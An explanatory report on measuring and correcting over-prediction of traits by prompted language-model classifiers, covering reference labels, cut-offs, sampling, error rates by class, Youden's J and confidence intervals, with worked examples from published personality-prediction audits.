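# Positivity bias in language-model classifiers: detecting, measuring and correcting the over-prediction of a trait

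## What it means for a classifier to over-predict a trait

A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model instructed in ordinary language to label texts. The label often records whether a trait is present, such as whether the author of a letter seems extraverted, whether a patient's account contains a symptom of depression, or whether a post is hateful. The classifier over-predicts the trait if it labels the trait as present in a larger share of the texts than the best available evidence supports. Researchers usually call this problem "positivity bias", a term that covers two different errors.

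### Prompted classifiers and their users

Until a few years ago, anyone who wanted software to sort texts had to train it. People read a sample of the texts and labelled each one by hand, and a program then learned from those examples which features of the language went with which label. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on text classification in the social sciences, describes a fundamental shift away from this practice since generative language models arrived. With such a model the training step can disappear. The user writes an instruction, appends the text and collects the answer. One line is enough:

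> Does the writer of the following text show extraversion? Answer 1 for yes or 0 for no.

A script repeats the request for every text in the collection and collects the ones and zeros that the model returns. The basic prompt is "zero-shot", meaning it contains no worked examples. An enriched prompt adds material such as a description of the trait, typical behaviour or lists of adjectives. Some models refuse the task or write a paragraph instead of a digit, and the user then has to decide how to count the text being classified.

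Social scientists are the best-documented users of language-model classifiers. According to *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a growing share of empirical work in social science relies on labels from language models. Researchers use the models to code stance, ideology, hate speech and the structure of discussions in datasets far larger than any human team could annotate. The models also appeal to personality researchers because labelled texts are scarce. Personality data are private, and analysing them takes professional skill. In their review of personality research, *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2024) saw zero-shot classification as a partial solution to the shortage, but judged that a model without special training was not suitable at the time for producing personality results directly.

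Outside research, recruiters can ask the same kind of question about an application letter, clinicians about a patient's notes and moderators about a reported post. Wen and colleagues list psychiatric clinics and credit services among the applications. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five models on personality traits, names hiring, healthcare and justice as fields in which misuse would carry high stakes. In a clinic or a hiring process, a false "present" mislabels a particular person, whereas in a study of a million posts it distorts a percentage.

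### Traits and the Big Five

Personality psychologists understand traits as enduring dispositions that organise how a person feels, thinks and behaves, in the wording of *Individual differences in emotional reactivity* (Nguyen, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). The most influential scheme, the Five Factor Model or "Big Five", sorts personality into five broad dimensions. Openness to experience is curiosity, imagination and receptivity to what is new or complex. Conscientiousness is self-discipline, organisation and reliability. Extraversion is sociability, enthusiasm and a liking for stimulation. Agreeableness is empathy, trust and cooperation. Neuroticism, the only one of the five whose name doesn't sound like a compliment, is a predisposition to negative emotion, including anxiety, anger and emotional instability.

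In this report, "trait" can mean a personality trait, a psychiatric symptom, or the hatefulness of a text. Unlike a personality trait, a symptom may pass within weeks, and hatefulness belongs to a text rather than to its author, but these differences matter little when checking a classifier. In each case, someone asks whether the trait is present, and the model returns yes or no.

That yes-or-no label is a simplification. Questionnaires place people on a scale for each of the Big Five, and much of the population scores somewhere in the middle. To call people "extraverted" or "not extraverted", somebody has to choose a cut-off on that scale, and the choice determines how many people the model should label extraverted.

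### The two-by-two table

Checking a classifier requires a second set of labels for the same texts. These reference labels may come from a questionnaire the text's author filled in, a human rater or a clinician, and they can also be wrong. Over-prediction is therefore, strictly, a mismatch between two sets of labels, and it is evidence about the model only to the extent that the reference labels are accurate.

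The arithmetic is easier to follow with numbers of people than with probabilities. *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* (Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues, 2021) cites research on a well-known puzzle about breast cancer screening, which about 4% of people solve when the facts are given as percentages and about 24% solve when the same facts are given as numbers of women.

In this invented example, 100 people each write a letter and complete a questionnaire. According to the questionnaire, 60 are agreeable and 40 are not. A language model then classifies each person from their letter, with the following result.

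| | Model label: present | Model label: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reference label: present** | 54 (true positives) | 6 (false negatives) | 60 |
| **Reference label: absent** | 24 (false positives) | 16 (true negatives) | 40 |
| **Total** | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The top row is the positive class, the people who have the trait according to the reference labels, and the row below it is the negative class. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) points out that the four inner cells describe the outcome completely. All the usual scores are fractions built from these cells. Medicine and machine learning use different names for several of these fractions, which causes much of newcomers' confusion.

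| Rate | What it measures | From the table | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of people who have the trait | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Share labelled present | Share of people to whom the model gives the trait | 78 / 100 | 78% |
| True positive rate, TPR (sensitivity, recall) | Share of the positive class labelled present | 54 / 60 | 90% |
| True negative rate, TNR (specificity) | Share of the negative class labelled absent | 16 / 40 | 40% |
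| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are correct | (54 + 16) / 100 | 70% |
| Precision (positive predictive value, PPV) | Share of "present" labels that are correct | 54 / 78 | 69% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and TPR | 2 × 54 / (2 × 54 + 24 + 6) | 0.78 |

TPR and precision are easy to confuse because they share a numerator, the 54 true positives. TPR divides it by the 60 agreeable people to give the share of them the model found, while precision divides it by the 78 people labeled "present" to give the share of those labels that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays close to the smaller value, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by doing well on only one of them.

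The invented classifier over-predicts agreeableness. It labels the trait present in 78 people, compared with 60 by the questionnaire, so its over-prediction ratio is 78 / 60, or 1.3. The surplus of 18 is the 24 false positives minus the 6 false negatives. A classifier can therefore get the total exactly right and still mislabel many people, if it makes as many false positives as false negatives.

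The model mislabels 24 of the 40 people who are not agreeable, so its false positive rate (one minus TNR) is 60%, even though an accuracy of 70% and an F1 of 0.78 may look respectable for a task as hard as judging character from a letter. A program that ignored the letters and answered "present" all 100 times would have an accuracy of 60%, a TNR of zero and an F1 of 0.75, only 0.03 lower than the language model's.

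Part of the explanation is that F1's formula ignores correctly labelled negatives, as Chicco and Jurman stress. Deleting the 16 true negatives from the table leaves F1 at 0.78. Accuracy does count them, but when one class is much larger than the other, it mostly reflects performance on the larger class.

### Over-prediction without a lean

A classifier can over-predict a trait without being biased towards the answer "present". If 10 of 100 people have a trait and a classifier labels 90% of each class correctly, it finds 9 of the 10 but also mislabels 9 of the other 90. It therefore labels 18 people as having the trait, an over-prediction ratio of 1.8, although its error rate is the same for both classes. Among the 60 agreeable and 40 other letter-writers, the same classifier would label 54 + 4 = 58 as agreeable, slightly too few.

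The over-prediction ratio depends on both the classifier's behaviour and the base rate of the trait. The true-positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) and true-negative rate (TNR, or specificity) don't depend on the base rate, because each is calculated within a single class. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on diagnostic tests, illustrates this with 500,000 simulated two-by-two tables. Sensitivity and specificity did not vary with prevalence, but the predictive values did.

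Presence bias is a tendency to answer "present" whatever the trait. A classifier with this bias has a high TPR and a low TNR, like the one in the table, with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 40%. The classifier with 90% for both rates does not have presence bias, even where it nearly doubles the apparent frequency of a rare trait.

### Presence bias and desirability bias

Writers on language models have used "positivity bias" in two senses, because "positive" has two meanings. In statistics, it means only that what is being tested for is present. In medicine this tends to be something bad, and Chicco and Jurman note that sick patients usually form the positive class and healthy people the negative one. In everyday speech, a positive judgement is a favourable one.

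Desirability bias is positivity bias in the favourable sense, a classifier's tendency to choose the answer that flatters the text's author. The idea comes from psychology, where "social desirability" refers to people's tendency to present themselves in a way that others will view favourably.

Presence bias and desirability bias both push a model towards labelling people agreeable, because "present" is also the flattering label. If a model labels 78 people agreeable where the questionnaire found 60, either bias could be responsible, and we can't tell which from the table. If the same counts were for neuroticism, presence bias would still explain the 78, but desirability bias would not, because the flattering label would be "absent" and the count should fall below 60. A model with both biases might even label about 60 people neurotic, because its errors in the two directions would roughly cancel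 and the total would look normal.

Most people would prefer to be open, conscientious and extraverted, just as they would prefer to be agreeable. Neuroticism is therefore the only Big Five trait that can separate the two biases when the question is asked in the usual way. Hatefulness and most psychiatric symptoms should also separate them.

The literature often confuses a bias toward predicting that a trait is present with a bias toward socially desirable scores. *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023), a study of letters written in Czech, uses "positivity bias" to mean assigning socially desirable scores, including low neuroticism. Wen and colleagues adopt this usage and attribute the bias to training on human preferences. Di Cursi and colleagues use "positive bias" to mean a lean toward predicting that a trait is present, but their survey of earlier work mixes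 the two meanings. It explains positivity bias as over-predicting the presence of traits, yet one of its examples is GPT-3, an older model that often rated people high in openness and low in neuroticism, and a low neuroticism score predicts that the trait is absent.

Some experiments do not offer "absent" as an answer. In *Artificial Impressions* (2025), models gave their impressions as "warm" or "cold" and as "competent" or "incompetent", and almost all were more likely to choose the favourable word. This looks like desirability bias, because each of the four words attributes something to a person. But a tally of answers cannot show over-prediction without a count of the messages that really were warm.

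A report of "positivity bias" is hard to interpret unless it names the trait and the direction of the error. A recruiter screening for conscientiousness would see too many suitable candidates under either presence bias or desirability bias. A clinician screening for anxiety would see too many cases under presence bias and too few under desirability bias, so a remedy for one could make the other worse.

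Over-prediction is common but not universal. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that three models with a neutral prompt labelled between 27.9% and 43.9% of a set of tweets as opposed to abortion, when the reference share was 67.5%. Anyone who relies on a prompted classifier therefore has to measure its bias for each combination of model, prompt and trait.

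## Fixing the reference labels and the test sample

Suppose a prompted classifier answers "present" for conscientiousness in 53% of the texts it reads. On Essays, a collection of student writing often used to test personality prediction, that is close to the labelled rate of 51% (1,253 of 2,467 texts). On Pandora, a collection of Reddit posts, it is about three times the labelled rate, because Di Cursi and colleagues counted the trait as present in only 2,512 of 14,221 texts, or 18%. Much of the difference between the two labelled rates comes from where researchers drew the line between "present" and "absent", though students may also be more conscientious than Reddit users. Over-prediction is undefined until someone draws that line and decides whose judgement it applies to.

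### Whose judgement counts

Most personality datasets take their reference labels from questionnaires that the people who wrote the texts fill in about themselves. They rate a series of statements from 1 to 5, and the trait score is the average rating. For statements that describe the opposite of the trait, the scorer first subtracts the rating from 6. The score measures how people see themselves across many situations, as far as they are willing to say.

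Psychologists test a questionnaire's reliability by giving it to the same people twice and correlating the scores, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. For the 44-item Big Five Inventory, *Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories* found correlations of 0.69 to 0.77 after five to six weeks, and gives 0.80 to 0.90 as the usual range for the English version after three months. Very short questionnaires are less reliable. The ten-item version has only two statements per trait. *Becoming as Open‐Minded and Organized as My Classmates?* used this version with a third statement added for agreeableness, and found that the two halves of each scale correlated at 0.33 to 0.62.

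A cut-off makes this unreliability more visible. If scores follow a bell curve and two sittings correlate at r, the share of people who land on the same side of the median both times is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. With r = 0.75, that share is 77%, so nearly a quarter of respondents would switch between "present" and "absent" in a few weeks. Most of them would be people who scored near the middle, and no classifier could match both sets of labels.

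Friends, relatives and colleagues can fill in the same questionnaire about the author, reporting behaviour they have seen rather than private feelings. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, argue that psychologists greatly underuse such ratings. The ratings agree moderately with self-reports. *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?* found average correlations ranging from 0.32 in Germany to 0.47 in Estonia across samples from four countries, with more agreement on assertiveness than on values. In *The Norwegian Adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*, colleagues' ratings correlated with self-reports at 0.53 for extraversion and 0.38 for agreeableness.

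By the same formula, a correlation of 0.4 means that self-reports and friends' ratings give the same label to about 63% of people when each set of scores is split at its median. A classifier that reproduced the friends' labels perfectly would therefore have a TPR and a TNR of only about 63% against the self-reports. The friends would not necessarily be wrong where the labels differ, since other people may know some things about a person better than that person does.

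Strangers who read only the text have the same evidence as the model. In *Let me read your mind*, Holleran and Mehl (2008) had nine strangers judge 90 people from their written streams of thought. According to a British Psychological Society digest, the strangers were most accurate on agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, and somewhat less accurate on extraversion and openness. It helps to average several readers' ratings. In *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a study of social media users in China, a single stranger's rating of extraversion correlated at 0.17 with the impression the user expected to make, while the average of several strangers' ratings correlated at 0.29.

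Readers' ratings are the natural reference for hatefulness, because no questionnaire accompanies the text. Readers often disagree, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns against treating all such disagreement as poor annotation, since it can be informative on contested subjects. Keeping every reader's rating as well as the majority vote preserves that information.

Labeling psychiatric symptoms usually requires a clinical interview. A clinician asks set questions, follows up on the answers and judges each symptom against written criteria for severity and duration. The clinician may also use the patient's manner or medical records, which a transcript leaves out. To check reliability, a second clinician can score a recording of the interview or interview the patient again, which is a more demanding test. Agreement varies by symptom and by how closely the interviewers follow the script,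 so a study needs to report its own agreement figure.

A study that uses interview transcripts may still take its reference labels from self-report rather than from a clinician. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used interviews of about 15 minutes with 518 adults, but took its reference scores from the ten-item self-report.

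### A trait in the text or a trait of its author

Someone who scores high on a neuroticism questionnaire can still write a cheerful letter. A model asked about the letter should answer "absent" for neuroticism, even though the label from the questionnaire is "present". In their basic prompt, Di Cursi and colleagues told the open models to evaluate the content of the text, "not the person", because many models refuse tasks framed as psychological assessment. But the reference labels described the person, so some of the answers counted as errors may be correct judgements of the text.

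The text may also contain no relevant evidence. *BIG5-TPoT* (2025) examined 5,810 newer essays by students who had answered a 60-item questionnaire. Three quarters of the essays had fewer than 55 sentences and might contain nothing relevant to some of the items. The problem is worse for Reddit posts, which have a median length of 25 words in Di Cursi and colleagues' Pandora sample. Each post is given its author's label, so a one-line joke about a film can be labelled conscientious. The sensible answer for such a text would be "cannot tell", but a yes-or-no prompt forces the model to guess, and its habitual guess is then measured as bias.

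The right reference labels depend on what the researcher wants to claim. Readers' ratings suit claims about what a text expresses, but claims about its author need labels from a questionnaire, people who know the author, or a clinician.

### Three datasets and their cut-offs

Di Cursi and colleagues tested their models on the Essays, MyPersonality (Facebook status updates) and Pandora datasets. The shares below come from the class counts they report.

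| | Essays | MyPersonality | Pandora |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Texts** | 2,467 | 250 | 14,221 |
| **Authors** | 2,467 | 250 | 1,608 |
| **Median length in words** | 726 | 318 | 25 |
| **Openness present** | 52% | 70% | 45% |
| **Conscientiousness present** | 51% | 52% | 18% |
| **Extraversion present** | 52% | 38% | 20% |
| **Agreeableness present** | 53% | 54% | 19% |
| **Neuroticism present** | 50% | 40% | 38% |

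The people who wrote the Essays corpus were mostly first-year psychology students at two Texas universities, according to *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025). They wrote down their thoughts as they came for 20 minutes and completed the 44-item questionnaire. In *Workshop on Computational Personality Recognition* (2013), Celli, Pianesi and colleagues split the scores at the median, labelling the upper half of the sample "present" and the lower half "absent". This method gives a base rate of about 50% in any sample, however common the trait is. *TxPI-u* (2018) notes that the corpus came with only the yes-or-no classes, so researchers using it could not try a different cut-off.

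Celli and colleagues also prepared the MyPersonality sample, from 250 Facebook users who had taken a 100-item questionnaire. They again report a median split, which should put about 125 people on each side, but for openness 176 people are labelled "present" and 74 are not. *Too Neurotic, Not Too Friendly* (Iacobelli and Culotta, 2013) instead describes the classes as derived from average scores, which could explain the imbalance. A cut-off calculated on a larger pool of Facebook users could also explain it. A program that always answers "present" for openness is right 70% of the time on this dataset.

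*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) took Pandora's labels from Reddit comments in which users had posted their own test results. The first 1,027 users had taken 12 different tests between them. Some gave raw scores, others gave percentiles (the share of test-takers a person outscored), and a few gave only a description such as "rock-bottom". The researchers converted everything to a scale of 0 to 100, as percentiles where they could. The average user scored 40 for conscientiousness and 37 for extraversion, so this group really does score low on both.

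To set a cut-off, Di Cursi and colleagues then stretched MyPersonality's scale of 1 to 5 over Pandora's scale of 1 to 100 and converted the highest MyPersonality score that still counted as "absent". They wanted to reserve "present" for strong cases. But the two scales are not equivalent, because Pandora's percentiles rank people, while MyPersonality's scores average their questionnaire answers. If the MyPersonality cut-off were 3.5, for example, a Reddit user would have to score above about 63 out of 100 to count as conscientious. An average person, at the 50th percentile, would convert to just under 3 and fall in the negative class.

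The instructions to the model have to use the same cut-off as the labels. Di Cursi and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer 1 for "high or moderate levels" of a trait, but a moderate scorer in Pandora could easily be labelled "absent". The over-prediction in that comparison is partly due to the instructions and the labels defining "present" differently.

Zhu and colleagues object to any high-or-low labels because the split discards the gradations that the questionnaire measured. If the original scores are available, it is better to fix the cut-off before running the model, state it in the prompt, and repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser cut-off. Celli and colleagues describe earlier work that experimented with only the highest and lowest scorers. Dropping everyone near the middle makes the labels cleaner, but the error rates then apply to a population without people with average scores.

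### When the reference label is wrong

An apparent false positive may be an error in the reference label. Suppose 20 of 100 people labelled negative actually have the trait, and the model has a true TPR of 90% and a true TNR of 80%. It will label 16 of the 80 real negatives "present", along with 18 of the 20 mislabelled people. The evaluator will count 34 false positives and a TNR of 66%, although 18 of the 34 are correct.

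Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand You Better?*, tried to measure how common such errors are. They studied self-reported Myers-Briggs labels, which sort people into 16 types. Three trained annotators read posts by 286 users of Twitter, Reddit and a personality forum, and the team judged about 30% of the labels incorrect.

That figure is better understood as how often the annotators' impressions differed from the users' self-reports. The annotators saw only the posts, and their agreement with each other, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.46 and 0.55. They labelled 160 of the 286 users as extraverts, while only 142 were extraverts by self-report. Li and colleagues suggest that social media brings out extraverted behaviour. A model that matched the annotators' labels exactly would over-predict extraversion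 by 13% relative to the self-reports.

Blind re-rating shows how much of a model's apparent error comes from the labels. The evaluator draws texts at random from all four cells of the two-by-two table and shuffles them. At least two qualified raters then label each text independently, using the written definition and cut-off, without seeing the model's answer or the original label. Similarly, Li and colleagues mixed doubtful items with ordinary ones when they sent them back to their annotators, to avoid steering the result.

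Re-rating only the false positives would bias the check, because every correction would raise the model's measured accuracy while errors among the true positives and true negatives went undetected. If raters overturn 30% of the false positives and also 30% of the true negatives, the model's disagreement with a negative label is not evidence that the label is wrong. Re-rating from text is also limited when the reference is a questionnaire or a clinical interview, because raters can establish that a text gives no sign of a trait, but not that its author lacks it.

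### How many texts the test needs

Because TPR and TNR each use only one class, each class needs its own sample size. For a rate near p, a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus d requires about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

texts from that class. For a TNR near 0.6 and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.84 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.0025, or about 370 negatives. A margin of 10 points needs only about 92. The 74 people without openness in MyPersonality would leave a TNR of 60% uncertain by 11 points either way, so it could be worse than a coin toss or better than two in three.

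The formula assumes that the texts are independent. Di Cursi and colleagues' sample from Pandora has about nine posts per author, and nine posts by one person, all with the same label, provide less information than nine posts by different people. The simplest remedy is to draw one post per author. An evaluator who keeps all the posts should calculate the interval by resampling authors rather than posts.

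### Oversampling the rarer class

A simple random sample is wasteful when a trait is rare. In Pandora, 18% of texts are positive for conscientiousness, so finding 370 positives would take a random draw of about 2,100 texts. If the reference labels already exist, the evaluator can instead draw 370 texts from each class without changing TPR or TNR.

Any figure that combines the classes now needs weights. Each sampled positive represents 2,512 / 370, or 6.8, texts in the full collection, and each sampled negative represents 11,709 / 370, or 31.6. In the balanced sample, a model with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 60% labels 296 positives and 148 negatives "present". That is 60% of the texts, so the over-prediction ratio is only 1.2. With the weights applied, the model labels 47% of the collection "present" against a base rate of 18%, and the ratio is 2.7.

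Often nobody knows the texts' true classes in advance, because labelling is expensive. The evaluator can then use the model's own answers to choose which texts the raters see. Say a model labels 1,000 of 10,000 posts hateful, and raters read 300 of those and 300 of the other 9,000. They find 150 hateful posts in the first group and 6 in the second. Without weighting the two groups, the model seems to have caught 150 of 156 hateful posts, a TPR of 96%. But each post read in the first group represents 3.3 posts and each in the second represents 30, so the weighted estimate is 500 hateful posts caught and 180 missed, a TPR of 74%. The estimate of missed posts is based on only six texts, which is a good reason to have the raters read more of the posts that the model did not label hateful.

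## Measuring the error in each class

Once the reference labels and test sample are settled, the evaluator runs the classifier, sorts the texts by reference label, and counts the correct answers in each class. Few studies of personality prediction include both counts. Di Cursi and colleagues give both for the most informative results of their November 2025 audit, which makes it a useful example.

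### Five models and two prompts

The audit covered GPT-4 and four small open models: Phi-3, Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The open models have between 3.8 and 8 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about a trillion. The audit excluded three other open models because they repeatedly failed to return a 0 or a 1.

Each request concerned one text and one trait. The simple prompt named the trait and instructed the model to output only 1 if the text expressed it or 0 if not. The enriched prompt added a textbook description of the trait, a list of questionnaire statements such as "Am the life of the party", and adjectives associated with each answer. It also instructed the model to consider implicit cues such as tone and vocabulary. Because of time and cost, GPT-4 received only a simple prompt, which was worded differently from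 the one used for the other models.

Running five models on three datasets for five traits gives 75 experiments with the simple prompt. Running the four open models with the enriched prompt adds 60, for a total of 135.

Di Cursi and colleagues then looked for experiments with at least minimally informative results. Accuracy and the F1 of the positive class both reached 0.5 in 45 of the 135 experiments. They also calculated F1 for the negative class, treating "absent" as the answer to be found, and only 13 experiments reached 0.5 in both classes. Six of those 13 used the simple prompt and seven used the enriched one. Seven of the 13 concerned agreeableness and none extraversion.

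The F1 threshold of 0.5 is easier to pass on some datasets than on others. On Essays, where each trait is present in about half the texts, tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5 in both classes. On Pandora, where 18% of texts are positive for conscientiousness, a classifier with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 70% would barely reach 0.5 in the positive class, despite being far better than any of the 13. The count of 13 therefore shows how rarely the models gave balanced answers, but it is a poor measure of how well they could distinguish texts with a trait from texts without it.

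### Openness on MyPersonality

The highest accuracy among the 45 experiments was 63.2%, for Llama 3.1 8B judging openness on MyPersonality with the enriched prompt. With the simple prompt, its accuracy was 58.7%, so a developer comparing accuracies would choose the enriched prompt.

The counts below follow from the published rates and class sizes. Those for the simple prompt cover 247 texts instead of 250 because the model gave three invalid answers. The last column shows results for a program that ignores the text and always answers "present".

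| | Simple prompt | Enriched prompt | Always "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True positives** | 107 | 145 | 176 |
| **False negatives** | 68 | 31 | 0 |
| **False positives** | 34 | 61 | 74 |
| **True negatives** | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| **TPR** | 61% | 82% | 100% |
| **TNR** | 53% | 18% | 0% |
| **Accuracy** | 58.7% | 63.2% | 70.4% |
| **F1 (positive class)** | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| **Share labelled present** | 57% | 82% | 100% |

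Accuracy and F1 both rank the three classifiers in the wrong order. The program that doesn't use the text at all comes first, and the prompt that gets more than half of each class right comes last.

Accuracy does this because it weights each class by its size:

accuracy = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × TNR

About 70% of the authors in MyPersonality count as open, so each point of TPR adds 0.7 points of accuracy and each point of TNR adds only 0.3. The enriched prompt raised TPR by 21 points, which added about 15 points of accuracy, and lowered TNR by 35 points, which removed about 10.

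A classifier that can't detect the trait at all can still raise its F1 by answering "present" more often. Suppose its answers are unrelated to the trait, and it answers "present" for a share q of the texts. If the base rate is b, its F1 is 2bq / (b + q), which rises with q. With b = 0.704 and q = 0.824, the formula gives 0.76, the same as the F1 of the enriched prompt.

Other papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. It is a better measure here because it falls from 0.56 with the simple prompt to 0.49 with the enriched one. But it also depends on the base rate and can't be compared between datasets.

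The next-highest accuracies were 62.8% for GPT-4 and 62.0% for Mistral, also for openness on MyPersonality. Both models were less accurate than the program that always answers "present". GPT-4 had a TPR of 79% and a TNR of 24%, and Mistral had a TPR of 75% and a TNR of 31%.

### Youden's J

Youden's J combines the two rates without reference to the base rate:

J = TPR + TNR − 1

This equals the TPR minus the false positive rate, so J measures how much more often the classifier labels the trait "present" in people who have it than in people who don't. J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that answers "present" equally often in both classes, whether for half the texts or all of them. If J is negative, the answers would be more useful reversed.

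For Llama on openness, J is 0.14 with the simple prompt and zero with the enriched one. With the enriched prompt, the model labelled 82% of the open authors and 82% of the others "open", so its answers contained no information about openness, even though its accuracy was the highest of the 45.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that if a classifier has the same TPR and TNR in two groups, the measured difference in a trait's share between them is the true difference multiplied by J. With a J of 0.14, a true gap of 20 percentage points between two groups of writers is measured as less than 3 points, and with a J of zero no gap is measured at all.

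Collot and colleagues recommend reporting J as balanced accuracy, the plain average of TPR and TNR. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as J, and a score of 50% means the classifier provides no information. To test this metric, they simulated 100,000 choices among three classifiers. They defined the best classifier as the one that most reliably ranked five systems by their rate of violations. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the best classifier 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

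J measures how informative a classifier is, but it doesn't show whether the classifier over-predicts or under-predicts. A TPR of 95% with a TNR of 19% gives a J of 0.14, and so does 57% for both. In an example from Collot and colleagues, two classifiers label 1,000 texts, of which 83 violate a safety policy. Classifier A has a TPR of 76% and a TNR of 85%, while B has 57% and 92%. A has the higher J, at 0.61 against 0.49, but it over-predicts more, flagging 196 texts to B's 116. A is therefore the better choice if the total will be corrected afterwards, and B is better if the raw total will be used.

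An evaluation therefore needs both TPR and TNR, with J as a summary. TPR minus TNR measures the lean toward predicting the trait. For Llama on openness, this lean was 8 points with the simple prompt and 65 with the enriched one.

### From error rates to the share labelled present

TPR, TNR and the base rate together determine how many texts the classifier will label "present":

share labelled present = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × (1 − TNR)

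If a classifier has a TPR and a TNR of 90% and 5% of the population has the trait, it labels 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14% of people "present", almost three times the true share. The first term is the true positives and the second is the false positives. The classifier has no presence bias, since its error rate is the same in both classes. It over-predicts the trait only because the negative class is much larger.

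Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where over-prediction begins. An imperfect classifier over-predicts whenever the base rate is below

(1 − TNR) / ((1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR))

and under-predicts above it. If both rates are 90%, the crossover is at 50%. For Llama with the simple prompt it is about 55%, which is why the model found too few open authors on MyPersonality, labelling 57% of them "present" when the base rate was 71%. The same model with the same error rates would find far too many on a dataset where openness was rare. With the enriched prompt the crossover is at 82%, and because J is zero, the model would label about 82% of any population open.

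The formula also explains why some good classifiers produce apparently alarming results. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a language model checked 300 generated texts for a positive diagnosis, and a human annotator reviewed its answers. The model labelled 51 texts positive, 19 of them wrongly, and missed no true positives. It over-predicted by a factor of 1.6, although its TPR was 100% and its TNR was about 93%.

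A poor classifier can also produce a correct total. *Two Wrongs, No Right* tested the open model Zephyr on tweets of which 43.0% were hateful, and Zephyr labelled 43.0% hateful. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and flagged 23.9% of the benign ones. The formula gives 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.43, so the two errors cancelled. They would not cancel on a collection with a different share of hateful tweets. If 10% were hateful, a classifier with the same error rates would label 28% hateful.

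Many papers publish precision and recall but not TNR. Recall divided by precision gives the over-prediction ratio, because the true positives in the two fractions cancel. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) gives a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.56 for samantha-mistral, a model adapted for psychology, so it assigned about 1.6 times as many labels as the human annotators did. A very small model, qwen3:0.6b, had a recall of 0.33 and a precision of 0.83, and assigned only 0.4 times as many. The best of the prompted models, gemma3:27b, came within about 5% of the right total. Working out TNR as well requires the base rate b:

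1 − TNR = TPR × (b / (1 − b)) × (1 − precision) / precision

### Confidence intervals

The TNR in the worked example is based on 72 texts for one prompt and 74 for the other. Di Cursi and colleagues publish their rates without intervals, but readers can calculate the intervals from the counts.

The textbook interval, which takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples and extreme rates. A classifier that labelled all 74 negatives "present" would have a TNR of zero and an interval of zero width, as if the evaluator had proved that it could never recognise a negative. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on synthetic and real evaluation data, and also settled on Wilson for yes-or-no results. For an observed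 rate p in n texts, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For zero correct out of 74 it runs from 0 to 5%. For Llama on openness it gives the following ranges.

| | Simple prompt | Enriched prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **TPR** | 54% to 68% | 76% to 87% |
| **TNR** | 41% to 64% | 11% to 28% |

The ranges for the two prompts are far apart, so even this small dataset shows clearly that the enriched prompt made the model more likely to answer "present".

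The evidence on J is weaker, because J inherits the uncertainty of both rates. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, its standard error is approximately

√(TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + TNR(1 − TNR)/n₀)

For the simple prompt, this gives a J between just above zero and 0.28, and for the enriched prompt, between −0.10 and 0.10. If the two sets of answers were independent, the difference in J could be from −0.03 to 0.31, so this experiment alone doesn't prove that the enriched prompt destroyed information. Both prompts were applied to nearly the same texts, so comparing the answers text by text might show whether it did, but that requires the individual answers.

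The highest J among the 45 experiments was 0.22, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.34, for Mistral judging agreeableness on MyPersonality with the enriched prompt. Di Cursi and colleagues single it out as their only consistently reliable result. However, the best of 135 results is likely to owe something to luck, which the interval does not account for. A fresh sample would probably give a lower figure.

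### Invalid answers

A prompted classifier can also fail to answer. Di Cursi and colleagues counted an output as valid only if it was, or began with, a 0 or a 1, and discarded the rest before calculating any rates. This removed few texts for most models, but with the simple prompt Phi-3 gave no valid answer for 80% to 85% of the Essays texts, depending on the trait. Some of its outputs were incoherent or based on a misunderstanding of the task, and others were refusals that cited too little context. GPT-4's failures, which were far fewer, came from its safety filters.

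The enriched prompt almost eliminated invalid answers, and the number from Phi-3 on Essays fell to zero. But Llama's invalid answers on Pandora, totalled across the five traits, rose from 281 with the simple prompt to 1,521 with the enriched one.

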